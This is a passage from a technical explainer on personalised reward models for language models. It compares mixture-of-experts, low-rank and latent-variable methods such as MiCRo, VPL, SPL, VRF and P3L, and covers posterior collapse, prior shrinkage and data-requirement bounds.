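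The router then learns to produce these weights from the prompt and the criterion. With $\tau = 1$, the update is Bayes' rule for a single choice. Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 or lower, which makes the update close to winner-takes-all, so the router in effect learns to pick the single best head for each example. At $\tau = 0.001$, if one head gives the chosen answer an 81% chance and another gives it 80%, the update multiplies the first head's weight relative to the second's by about 250,000.

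The MiCRo paper tests its method on the dataset by Pitis and colleagues, in which the better answer depends on the criterion. The first stage trained on pairs from nine criteria, mixed together without criterion labels. The table shows accuracy on six of the criteria for three of the ten heads and the finished model.

| Criterion | Single reward model | Head 4 | Head 8 | Head 9 | MiCRo after stage 2 |
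|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 47% | 100% | 28% | 92% | 92% |
| Scientific rigour | 33% | 95% | 21% | 89% | 81% |
| Factual accuracy | 42% | 96% | 31% | 87% | 86% |
| Creativity | 68% | 33% | 90% | 46% | 63% |
| Storytelling | 84% | 35% | 88% | 51% | 75% |
| Humour | 88% | 35% | 95% | 94% | 91% |

The ten heads separated opposing criteria without labels, but they fell into only about two broad patterns. Six favoured creative or entertaining answers and did badly on clarity and accuracy, while three did the reverse. The remaining one, head 9, combined clarity and rigour with humour.

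Across all nine criteria, the single model averaged 65.9% and the finished MiCRo model 82.2%. Picking the best head for each criterion from the test results would give 92.1%, so the router still often chose badly. Part of MiCRo's lead comes from having the criterion in its prompt, since the single model was trained only on the choices. On HelpSteer2, where the criteria conflict less, the lead shrank to two points (78.3% against 76.3%).

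### What the experts specialise in

MiCRo is a mixture-of-experts reward model, in which each head is an "expert". In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) examined whether such experts learn distinct roles. They retrained MiCRo on questions and answers from 16 Reddit communities and found that its router gave every expert almost the same weight, whatever the question, so it did little more than average their scores. The result was much the same when they removed the penalty that encourages equal weights.

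Wang and colleagues kept the architecture and added three penalties to the loss, calling the result a sparse mixture of experts. The first penalty pushes the router to concentrate on a few experts for each prompt. The second keeps the average use of the experts even across prompts. Together, they let one expert handle all the cooking questions and another all the legal ones, whereas MiCRo's penalty pushes for equal weights on every prompt. The third discourages experts from giving similar reward gaps to the same pairs.

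The Reddit questions were sorted into academic, professional, cooking and fiction categories, but these labels were left out of training. An expert's purity is the share of its 50 highest-weighted test questions that belong to its main category.

| Model, five experts | Accuracy | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 70.7% | – |
| Mixture of experts, no added penalty | 72.9% | 60.8% |
| MiCRo | 72.6% | 50.3% |
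| Sparse mixture of experts | 70.2% | 84.8% |

The sparse version was the only one whose experts covered all four categories, but it lost the accuracy that the other mixtures had gained over a single model. Wang and colleagues trace the loss to the router, which often failed to give the best expert the most weight on academic and professional questions.

They then trained 20 experts on a sample of preference-700K, which combines several public datasets. A language model described what each expert's highest-weighted prompts had in common. One expert handled competition mathematics, and others handled code, summaries, legal advice, or problems with cooking and home repairs. On the 10% of prompts where an expert had the most weight, its accuracy was a mean of 15 points above that of the average expert. For the mathematics expert, the gap was 32 points. Some experts were near-duplicates. Three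 specialised in harmful requests, and the weights of two of these had a correlation of 0.96.

These groups consist of questions rather than people, because the router receives only the prompt and nothing in the training data links one person's choices to each other. *PrefMoE* (2026) gives its gate the behaviour being judged instead of a text prompt, but this input still describes the situation rather than the judge.

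The experts can nevertheless be combined to model a user's preferences. Wang and colleagues froze them and adapted only the router to each of seven criteria in the Pitis dataset, using 50 examples per criterion. They did this for models trained on preference-700K and for models trained on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The table shows average accuracy. HyRe is an earlier method that reweights an ensemble of 20 reward models.

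| Model | preference-700K, before adapting | preference-700K, after | LMArena, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyRe | 43.5% | 49.5% | 80.0% |
| Mixture of experts, no added penalty | 43.9% | 53.5% | 78.7% |
| MiCRo | 43.9% | 53.3% | 76.4% |
| Sparse mixture of experts | 46.3% | 72.1% | 79.2% |

The gain on preference-700K was large at 25.8 points, and five examples were enough to gain about 14. But when trained on LMArena, the sparse model scored only half a point above the ordinary mixture and slightly below HyRe. Distinct experts seem to help most when the original model's preferences conflict with the new criterion, as they did for the models trained on preference-700K.

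The researchers also simulated five users whose preferences were weighted combinations of ten existing reward models. Adapting the router raised the sparse model's accuracy by 2.5 points to 94.1%, while the other two mixtures became slightly worse. The single reward model scored 92.4% without adaptation, so there was little room to improve.

### Tastes outside the prototypes, and groups that disappear

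Like LoRe, PAL can't represent preferences outside the range of the patterns it combines. In the length example, it can represent any ideal length between 50 and 250 words, so the closest it can get to a user's ideal of 400 words is 250. If offered answers of 300 and 450 words, this user would choose the shorter one 32% of the time, but the model would predict 98%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of users arrive.

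If $K$ is too small, the model can merge a small group into a larger one. Suppose a sixth of group B, or 5% of all users, disagrees with everyone else on a second kind of pair. These dissenters choose answer 1 on such pairs with probability 0.1, and all other users choose it with probability 0.9. The dissenters agree with the rest of group B on the original kind of pair, so there are now three patterns. If the developer sets $K = 2$ and has enough choices to assign every user to a pattern, the fit with the lowest loss merges the dissenters with the rest of group B. The merged pattern predicts answer 1 with probability 0.77 on the second kind of pair.

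With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, average accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%, but accuracy for the dissenters falls from 90% to 50%. A developer who chooses $K$ by average held-out accuracy could easily decide that a third pattern isn't worth adding.

Setting $K$ too high is usually less harmful. Shen and colleagues found that MiCRo's best heads stayed about as accurate as $K$ grew, although the router needed more labelled examples to choose among them. They suggest removing duplicates by merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated, but a developer should first check that the heads don't differ on the few pairs that matter to a small group. In the example above, the dissenters' pattern matches that of the rest of group B on half of the pairs.

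### When each person makes only one choice

Even with the right $K$, the data may not determine the patterns. In an example from Chidambaram and colleagues, half of a population has some set of linear reward weights and the other half has the opposite weights. If each person judges one pair, every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody had any preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that forced choices can also hide indifference, because someone with no preference still has to pick an answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous choices don't even reveal the average reward across users.

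The exactly mirrored population is a special case. In the 70/30 example, the choice rates among three answers fit no single Bradley–Terry model, so even anonymous pairs contain some evidence of a mixture. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes two standards of identifiability. Strict identifiability requires the data to determine the patterns in every case, apart from the order in which they are numbered. A 2019 proof shows that Bradley–Terry mixtures fail this standard. Generic identifiability allows exceptions that make up a negligible fraction of all possible cases. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) applies the generic standard to mixtures of two types of user. Both standards assume that the choice rates are known exactly. With a limited number of choices, a population close to an exception can be almost as hard to separate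 into groups as the exception itself.

Chidambaram and colleagues address this by asking each person to pick the best of three answers. Suppose half the population gives three answers rewards of 2.2, 0 and −2.2, and the other half gives them the reverse. Every pair still splits 50/50. But with all three on offer, about 45% of people pick the first answer, 10% the middle one and 45% the last, whereas an indifferent population would pick each a third of the time. Using a 2012 result from econometrics, they show that such choices determine the whole distribution of linear preferences if the answers vary enough. This reveals which patterns exist and how common they are, but one choice is still weak evidence of which pattern a particular person follows.

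## How is a hidden user variable inferred from a few choices?

A latent-variable model represents each user as a vector $z$ in a continuous space, called the latent user variable, whereas a mixture model describes each user using a fixed number of patterns. A second neural network, the encoder, usually estimates $z$ from the user's choices in a single pass, without the optimisation that PAL and the low-rank reward models run for each new user.

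Poddar and colleagues applied this approach to reward models in 2024 with Variational Preference Learning (VPL). VPL needs several choices from the same person but no information about which group that person belongs to.

### From labelled pairs to a reward

VPL infers the hidden user variable $z$ from a user's preference pairs, usually two to eight of them. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a vector, and a small network combines the vectors of the chosen and rejected answers into one summary per pair. An attention layer then merges the summaries and outputs a normal distribution for each dimension of $z$. The mean $\mu$ is the best guess, and the standard deviation $s$ measures the uncertainty. With GPT-2 as the language model, $z$ has 512 dimensions.

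The model then draws a random $z$ from these bell curves. Another network, the decoder, takes this $z$ and the vector for a new answer, and returns the reward $r(x,y,z)$. Because $z$ varies more for a user the encoder is unsure about, the decoder has to learn rewards that work reasonably well across the range of likely values.

Let $C$ be the pairs that the encoder reads and $(x,y^+,y^-)$ a further pair from the same user. Training maximises the average over users of

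$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z)-r(x,y^-,z)\big)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z\mid C)$ is the encoder's output and $p(z)$ is the prior, a distribution describing users about whom the model knows nothing. The prior is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension.

The first term is the Bradley–Terry log-probability of the user's choice, averaged over the random draws of $z$. It rewards the encoder for capturing whatever helps to predict this user. The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's output and the prior. It discourages the encoder from returning a confident estimate of a user without good evidence. In one dimension the divergence equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2)$, which is zero if the encoder returns the prior and 2.3 nats if it returns a mean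 of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The weight $\beta$ scales the penalty.

At $\beta=1$, this objective is a lower bound on the log of the choice's average probability over all possible values of $z$. Computing that average exactly is impractical, so training maximises the bound instead.

### What VPL achieved on simulated users

The simplest test used a synthetic dataset called Pets, in which two simulated users both liked birds most and rabbits least but disagreed about cats and dogs. VPL predicted every choice between cats and dogs correctly, while a pooled model predicted 63.3% of them correctly.

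The harder tests used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers on several qualities. Poddar and colleagues created one simulated user for each quality, who always chose the answer that scored higher on that quality. The two-type test had one user who favored helpfulness and one who favored honesty. The four-type test added a user for instruction-following and a user for truthfulness.

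| Model | Two types, GPT-2 | Two types, Llama 2 7B | Four types, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.8% | 47.2% | 53.5% |
| Distributional preference learning | 49.6% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| VPL | 74.8% | 76.4% | 61.5% |

VPL still beat the other models when the researchers reversed 25% of the labels that its encoder read at test time. When they reversed 50%, the labels carried no information, and VPL's accuracy fell to that of the pooled model. With only the honesty user in the data, there was nothing to personalise, and VPL scored about the same as an ordinary reward model (77.2% against 77.0%).

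These users were easy to identify partly because the encoder's pairs came from a fixed pool of 100 questions with GPT-2 and 16 with Llama 2. The setting therefore resembles a sign-up questionnaire more than an ordinary chat history, which Poddar and colleagues name as a limitation.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Some choices carry far more information about the user than others. In the running example, a user's choice on the disputed pair carries 0.32 nats of information about whether the user belongs to group A or B, while a choice on a pair where both groups prefer the same answer equally often carries none. In one of the simulated robot tasks, VPL needed more answers to identify a user because many of the questions did not distinguish between groups of users.

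Because the encoder also outputs its uncertainty about $z$, a developer can search for informative questions. VPL's active method samples many possible sets of questions and estimates how much the answers to each set would reduce that uncertainty. For a set of eight yes-or-no comparisons, this requires running the encoder on all 256 combinations of answers. The developer runs this search once after training and gives every new user the most informative set. PReF instead chooses each question based on the user's previous answers.

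The chosen questions needed half as many answers as random ones to reach the same performance. Poddar and colleagues tested this only in simulated robot control, where a user might want a bowl on the desk or on the sofa, and mention chatbots as a possible use.

### When the model stops using the hidden variable

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can fail without any obvious sign. The encoder returns nearly the same bell curve for every user, and the decoder predicts choices from the text of the answers alone, so the model becomes a pooled reward model with an unused input. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already well known in other models with the same structure.

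To detect it, they counted active dimensions, those in which the encoder's mean varies noticeably between users. On the four-type UltraFeedback test, none of VPL's 1,024 dimensions were active at any of three penalty weights, with either of two Llama 3 models. With the 3-billion-parameter model, VPL's accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 57.1% for a pooled model.

A large penalty can make collapse the best solution. In the running example, a vector $z$ that separates groups A and B perfectly must carry at least 0.61 nats of information about each user, so at $\beta=1$ the penalty is at least 0.61 nats. The gain on one disputed pair is only 0.32 nats. When each $z$ is used to predict only one choice, the objective is therefore higher if $z$ carries no information about the user. This is true of any population, because $z$ can't carry more information about a single choice than it carries about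 the user. In the example, encoding the group improves the objective only when $\beta$ is below about 0.5.

That can't be the whole explanation here, because Kim and Kim's penalty weights ranged from only 0.0000003 to 0.00003. They point to how training proceeds. Preferences between long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so the encoder's early output is of little use, while the decoder receives the full prompt and answer and can already predict many choices from them. Once the decoder relies on the text alone, an informative $z$ doesn't improve its predictions, and even a tiny penalty gradually pushes the encoder's output back to the prior.

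Active dimensions don't guarantee that the vector is useful. On the two-type test with the smaller Llama model, 88% of VPL's dimensions were active at one penalty weight, but its accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for the pooled model.

### The swapped user

Kim and Kim also devised a more direct check. They swap the chosen and rejected answers in every pair of a user's record and give the result to the encoder as if it came from a new user. Someone who picked answer 2 three times on the disputed pair becomes someone who picked answer 1 three times.

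A collapsed encoder returns the same output for the original and swapped records. In a run on Pets where VPL worked, the swap reversed the sign of the mean ($\mu_{\text{swap}}\approx-\mu$) and left the uncertainty unchanged. This makes sense because the swapped record shows the opposite preferences but contains just as much evidence.

Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), trains the encoder to behave like this. It adds a small multiple of the following loss:

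$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of the variance, cos is the cosine similarity, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The first term is zero when the two means point in opposite directions, and the second is zero when the two lists of log-variances point in the same direction.

SPL also changes the distribution of $z$ and the way the decoder uses it. A bell curve has a single peak, so it poorly describes a user who might belong to either of two camps. SPL therefore reshapes the curve in two steps with an inverse autoregressive flow. Each step shifts $z$ based on the part of the encoder's output that changes sign under a swap, and stretches it based on the part that stays the same. The decoder then uses $z$ to rescale and shift the features of an answer, instead of just receiving $z$ as an extra input.

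With all three parts, accuracy on the four-type test rose to 61.6% with the smaller Llama model and 62.2% with the larger one. Most dimensions stayed active. Training took about 2% more computing time than training VPL.

With the larger model, the swap loss alone did not prevent collapse and left every dimension inactive. The flow alone reached 59.1% accuracy, and adding either the swap loss or the new decoder raised this to 62.1%. The swap loss mattered more with the smaller model, where removing it from the full method cut accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. The gains also depended on having enough choices. When each user supplied only two to four pairs, SPL scored 58.1% and the pooled model 56.9%.

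An encoder could pass the swap check without learning how users differ. Swapping every pair also reverses the preferences that everyone shares, which creates an imaginary user who likes wrong answers. The encoder could then pass by detecting only that real users prefer correct answers. A stricter test is to score one user's choices with another user's $z$. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, trains with the swap loss but evaluates its model by comparing how it performs with each user's own vector and with a shuffled one.

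### Why the two sets of results differ

VPL scored 25 points higher than a pooled model on the two-type test in Poddar and colleagues' paper, but did almost no better than one on the test in Kim and Kim's. Both tests come from UltraFeedback and have the same name, but the researchers built them differently.

| | Poddar and colleagues | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B |
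| Examples per user type, two-type test | about 4,000 | about 31,000 |
| Examples per user type, four-type test | about 7,500 | about 31,000 |
| Penalty weight $\beta$ | 0 | 0.000003 |
| Pooled model, two types | 49.8% | 62.3% |
| VPL, two types | 74.8% | 62.4% |
| SPL, two types | – | 63.3% |
| Pooled model, four types | 53.5% | 57.1% |
| VPL, four types | 61.5% | 57.0% |
| SPL, four types | – | 61.6% |

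Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which their two simulated users agreed or had no clear preference. The users made opposite choices on all the remaining pairs, so no pooled model could do better than chance. In the four-type test, they removed only pairs on which all four users agreed, so a pooled model could still learn preferences that some of the users shared.

Kim and Kim's test almost certainly includes many pairs on which the two user types agree, because their pooled model scored 62.3% on two types. If both users judged every pair, they must have agreed on at least a quarter of them, and on more if the pooled model made mistakes on those. The size of the dataset also suggests this. VPL's 61.5% and SPL's 61.6% on four types therefore come from different tests, and their similarity is a coincidence.

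The mix of test pairs explains why the baselines differ but not why VPL showed no gain, because VPL could still have improved on the pairs where users disagree. Part of the reason is probably the eight choices that the encoder reads for each user. Poddar and colleagues filtered the data partly to keep uninformative pairs out of this input. When users agree on many of the eight pairs, the encoder has less information about the individual user and is less likely to become useful early in training.

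The penalty may matter too. Poddar and colleagues switched it off for UltraFeedback, while Kim and Kim tried three positive weights but not zero. Without a penalty, nothing pushes the encoder back to the prior, though the decoder could still learn to ignore $z$. Running VPL on the larger dataset with $\beta=0$ would help distinguish between these explanations.

### A hidden variable with shared reward directions

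VPL's decoder can turn $z$ into almost any reward function, so it is flexible but has a lot to learn. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, restricts the role of the hidden variable. Its reward is a weighted sum of a few shared rewards, as in a low-rank reward model, and the encoder only has to infer the weights.

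VRF's encoder reads each of the user's pairs separately and returns a bell curve for it, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ in each of 64 dimensions. It combines them by

$$\mu_u=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2},\qquad s_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}.$$

Clear evidence thus counts for more than vague evidence. Each of the $K$ shared rewards has a bell curve in the same space as the user's, and $K$ is 8 or 12 in the main tests. A shared reward gets more weight the closer its bell curve is to the user's in position and width. The weights are positive and add up to 1, as in LoRe.

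VRF also makes its predictions more cautious when the shared rewards disagree. Let $m$ be the weighted average of the reward gaps they give for a pair of answers, and $v$ the weighted variance of those gaps. VRF then predicts the choice from the gap

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}.$$

Suppose a model gives a new user weights of 0.21 and 0.79 on two shared rewards, whose gaps on the disputed pair are +2.2 and −2.2. The weighted average gap is −1.3, and the correction shrinks it to −0.9. If all the weight were on one shared reward, $v$ would be zero and the correction would not change the gap.

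The user's standard deviation $s_u$ is an imperfect measure of uncertainty because, by the formula above, it shrinks with every additional pair, whether or not the pairs agree. For example, two pairs with means of +1 and +1 give the same $s_u$ as two pairs with means of +1 and −1 if the individual standard deviations are equal. The correction to the reward gap partly compensates for this, because conflicting choices tend to place a user between several shared rewards, where $v$ is large.

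The VRF experiments used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and three datasets. PersonalLLM's users are simulated, and each weights the scores of ten existing reward models differently. The other two datasets, TL;DR and PRISM, record real people's choices. The table shows accuracy for new users, who each supplied an average of 9 pairs on PersonalLLM, 50 on TL;DR and about 10 on PRISM.

| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
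|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

VPL was less accurate than the pooled model on all three datasets. This agrees with Kim and Kim's finding that VPL performs poorly outside its original tests, although researchers often tune rival methods less carefully than their own. VRF beat the pooled model by 4.6 points with simulated users and by 1.4 to 2.0 points with real ones. On TL;DR, VRF's accuracy varied by about a point between runs.

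The encoder found a new PRISM user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for the methods that run an optimisation. These times exclude the time the language model takes to read the user's choices. VRF's advantage over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when a PRISM user had supplied only one pair.

### Why a prior pulls unusual users towards the average

When a user has made few choices, the prior has a strong influence on the estimate of $z$. Statisticians call this effect shrinkage. Take a one-dimensional $z$ with a standard prior, so that typical users are near 0 and about two-thirds of people lie between −1 and 1. Suppose that each choice gives a noisy reading of the user's position with an error variance of 4. After $n$ choices, Bayes' rule gives the estimate

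$$\hat z=\frac{n}{n+4}\times(\text{average reading}).$$

After two choices, the estimate moves only a third of the way from 0 to the average reading. The table compares the expected squared error with and without the prior, for a fairly typical user at 0.5 and a very unusual one at 3.

| Choices | Weight on the readings | Error without prior | Error with prior, user at 0.5 | Error with prior, user at 3 |
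|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 2.00 | 0.33 | 4.22 |
| 8 | 67% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.22 |
| 32 | 89% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

For the typical user, the prior removes most of the noise from having only two choices. For the unusual user, it more than doubles the error, because the model treats real evidence of an uncommon taste as probable noise. In this example, the prior reduces the expected error for anyone within $\sqrt{2+4/n}$ of the centre. With two choices, that distance is 2, so if the prior describes the population correctly, it reduces the expected error for 95% of people and increases it for the other 5%.

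The prior pulls an estimate towards the centre less strongly when there are more choices, or when the questions are more informative, because these lower the error variance of each reading. The prior is most useful when choices are few and noisy and most people are close to the centre. It is least suitable when users fall into separate groups. If half the users are near −2 and half near +2, a prior centred on 0 pulls every estimate towards a position that no user holds.

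VRF uses a mixture of the shared rewards' bell curves as its prior, rather than a prior with a single centre, so the estimate for a user with little data is pulled towards nearby common patterns. The VRF paper also tests the standard prior and no prior. The table shows the accuracy for new users.

| Prior | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 60.3% | 60.8% |
| Single bell curve centred on 0 | 91.4% | 60.8% | 60.3% |
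| Mixture of shared patterns | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

On PersonalLLM, the single-centre prior was worse than no prior. On the other two datasets, the difference between the two was about as large as the variation between runs. When the strength of the mixture prior, $\beta$, was set to four values from 0 to 0.1, accuracy was highest at 0.001 on all three datasets. A mixture prior still pulls users towards common patterns, which leaves someone who is far from all of them at a disadvantage.

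Setting $\beta$ to zero doesn't remove shrinkage entirely. The encoder learns from the average loss over all training users, so when a record is ambiguous, its estimate is whatever was most common among users with similar records. To correct for an encoder that fits the population better than the individual, *VISTA* starts from the encoder's estimate, keeps the decoder fixed and adjusts the user's mean for 100 steps to fit that user's answers. This should help people with unusual but consistent answers, but it may fit noise when a user has given only a few answers.

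### Learning from a crowd without names

All these encoders need training data that show which choices came from the same person. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) present P3L, a method that can train without this information, though a new user's choices must still be linked to each other. They developed it for robots and simulated vehicles, where people compare two recorded movements instead of two texts.

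P3L first trains a network, without using preferences, to turn each movement into a vector. For every pair in the crowd data, it subtracts the vector of the rejected movement from that of the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these differences vary most. P3L keeps each direction and its opposite because, as in LoRe, its weights can't be negative.

A new user then judges between 15 and 250 pairs, depending on the task. If $d_j$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected movements in the user's pair $j$, direction $w_i$ gets a weight proportional to

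$$\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln\sigma(w_i^\top d_j)\Big).$$

The user's reward is the weighted sum of the directions. This design has no encoder that could collapse, and the same formula works for any number of choices.

P3L is consistent with the earlier result that anonymous choices can't reveal how preferences vary between people, because it doesn't recover the crowd's preferences. Reversing a choice changes the sign of a difference vector but not the spread of the vectors around zero. Principal component analysis measures spread around the mean, so the crowd's choices affect the directions only through the average difference, which is close to zero when people's preferences balance out. The directions therefore mostly describe how the recorded movements differ. If people care about a quality that hardly varies in the recordings, P3L is likely to miss it.

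The formula for the weights also has built-in shrinkage, because it averages the log-probabilities, whereas Bayes' rule adds them. More choices make the average more precise but don't keep concentrating the weights on one direction. Suppose one direction gives group A's rewards and its opposite gives group B's. For a user who picks answer 2 nine times in ten, the weight on B's direction settles at about 0.85 as choices accumulate, so the reward gap stays near −1.55 instead of reaching −2.2. The ranking is still correct, and on a simulated robot-arm task, P3L was about as accurate with few choices as with many.

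Kalra and colleagues also built a version that trains the network using the identities of the people in the crowd. Each simulated user cared about one goal, such as driving fast or opening a microwave. The table shows average accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Task | Pooled model | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, three users | 70.2% | 66.7% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
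| Robot arm, four users | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid robot, five users | 76.3% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen robot, four users | 55.3% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

The anonymous version beat VPL on every task, although VPL had access to the identities. Kalra and colleagues report posterior collapse in VPL on the humanoid and kitchen tasks, but they describe a numerical failure, in which the encoder stopped producing valid numbers. This is a different problem from a working encoder whose output the decoder doesn't use. They got VPL to train by giving it fewer pairs at a time.

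P3L did especially well with users whose goal no training user shared. On the robot-arm task, its anonymous version correctly predicted 94.3% of these users' choices, compared with 42.3% for VPL. This fits how P3L finds its directions, because the recordings can include movements towards a goal that no training user wanted.

Good predictions did not always produce good behaviour. The anonymous version predicted 72% of choices correctly, but the kitchen robot trained on its inferred rewards completed the user's preferred task 5% of the time. When trained on rewards from the version that used identities, the robot succeeded 66% of the time.

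## How much data does each design need?

Whether a developer can feasibly build a personalised reward model depends on how many training users there are, how many preference pairs each one supplies, and how many pairs a new user has to supply. A separate model for each person needs thousands of pairs from that person, but no data from other users. A latent-variable model can estimate a new user's preferences from a few choices, but only after it has trained on data from many other people.

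Real datasets tend to have many people or many choices per person, but not both. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 40 people in TL;DR who had judged at least 50 pairs, and these people averaged about 3,750 pairs each. Their PRISM data covered 1,287 people, with about six conversations each.

### What sharing saves

Suppose 1,000 training users supply 200 pairs each. A full head has 4,096 weights, and 200 choices can't determine them because infinitely many heads would fit those choices perfectly but make different predictions for the next pair. A rank-8 head has only eight weights per user. By the earlier approximation of $d/(2N)$, estimating them from 200 pairs adds 8/400 = 0.02 nats of loss per new pair.

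The model must also learn the 32,768 numbers in its shared directions, but it learns those from all 200,000 pairs. The table shows how the two data requirements change with the size of the dataset.

| Training users | Pairs per user | Extra loss from user weights | Extra loss from shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.020 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
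| 10,000 | 20 | 0.200 | 0.082 |

Recruiting more users improves the estimates of the shared directions, but not of existing users' weights. With 20 pairs per user, the weights become the main source of error, even though the total number of pairs is the same as in the first row.

Sharing directions causes a permanent error for any user whose preferences don't fit them. If a user picks answer 1 on 90% of some kind of pair, but the eight directions can predict at most 66%, the error adds 0.16 nats of loss per such pair, however many choices the user makes. A full head could avoid this loss, but by the same approximation it would need about 13,000 pairs from that user to perform better than the shared directions. In practice full heads do better than this estimate, because developers start them from a pretrained reward model and limit how far they move. Still, for a user with a few hundred pairs,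 slightly wrong shared directions usually cause less error than fitting a full head.

### More raters or more pairs from each?

Barreto and colleagues derived a bound that separates the number of raters from the number of pairs per rater. It limits how far a given model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. With $m$ raters who judge $n$ pairs each, and the loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

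$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{a}{n}+b\right)}\right]$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $g=\ln(2/\delta)$. Here $a$ is how much the loss varies between one rater's pairs, averaged over raters, and $b$ is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater.

Collecting more pairs per rater shrinks only the term $a/n$. The term $b$ remains, so with a fixed set of raters some error is left however many pairs each rater judges. Adding raters shrinks the whole bound towards zero, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. The table gives the bound at 95% confidence for two variances invented for illustration, $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.01$.

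| Raters | Pairs per rater | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.042 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.008 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The first, third and fourth rows all use 20,000 pairs. For a fixed number of pairs, the bound is lowest when each pair comes from a different rater, and Barreto and colleagues suggest getting as close to this as is practical.

A developer shouldn't follow that advice exactly. The bound applies to a model chosen before seeing the data, but a personalised model also has to fit each rater's weights, and one pair per rater leaves no data to check the fit. Barreto and colleagues apply their theory to new users by treating this fitting as part of the model, so each rater has to supply some pairs for fitting and at least one more for testing. A sensible approach is to collect enough pairs per person to fit that person's weights, then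 spend the rest of the budget on more people.

A second bound covers the model that training selects and adds a penalty for the variety of models it could have selected. If users all agree, a model that distinguishes between them has the same best possible loss as a pooled one but generally needs more data to reach it. The extra flexibility can be worth the additional data only when users disagree.

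In their experiments, accuracy for 500 new simulated raters rose with the number of training raters, as the theory predicts. Thirty choices from a new rater were enough to adapt the model well, and further choices helped only slightly.

### Does it matter who the users are?

A thousand people with identical tastes teach a model little more about how tastes vary than one person does. Kang tries to make this precise for models with shared features and a linear head for each user. Suppose a model has the features of some answer wrong by an amount $g$. The error changes user $u$'s reward by $g^\top w_u$, so its average squared effect across users is

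$$g^\top G\,g,\qquad G=\mathbb{E}_u\big[w_u w_u^\top\big].$$

If this is zero, no user's choices can reveal the error.

In the running example, group A has weights (1, 1) on correctness and style, and group B has (1, −1). Suppose the model overrates an answer's correctness by one unit and underrates its style by one unit. These errors cancel in group A's reward but add up to 2 in group B's. Since group B has a weight of 0.3 in the average, the average squared effect is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Group B's choices therefore reveal a mistake that can't be detected from any number of choices by group A.

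Kang's theorem concerns a system that keeps learning from users' choices among its own answers. It measures the reward lost whenever the model's top answer isn't the user's real favourite. The theorem assumes that

- rewards follow the shared-feature form exactly, and the true model belongs to a bounded set that the developer searches;
- there is a fixed, finite set of users;
- each user's favourite answer to a prompt beats the runner-up by at least some fixed margin.

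If the users' weights together cover every direction that can change which answer is best, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. This holds whenever the matrix $G$ has full rank. If the weights don't cover those directions, then under the theorem the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Logarithmic growth is slow, since going from one million to two million interactions adds only as much loss as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

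The negative half is hard to reconcile with the paper's assumptions. If two candidate models give every user almost the same reward for every answer, the fixed margin ensures that they also rank the same answer first for each user. An error that nobody's choices reveal then wouldn't give these users worse answers, and the diversity condition apparently couldn't fail. The paper's result for data collected in advance is another reason for doubt. According to the abstract, this result depends on diversity, but the theorem requires only the other assumptions.

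Diversity matters more clearly for people outside the training set, whom the theorem doesn't cover. A model trained only on group A could make the error above without its predictions suffering until it was used for someone in group B.

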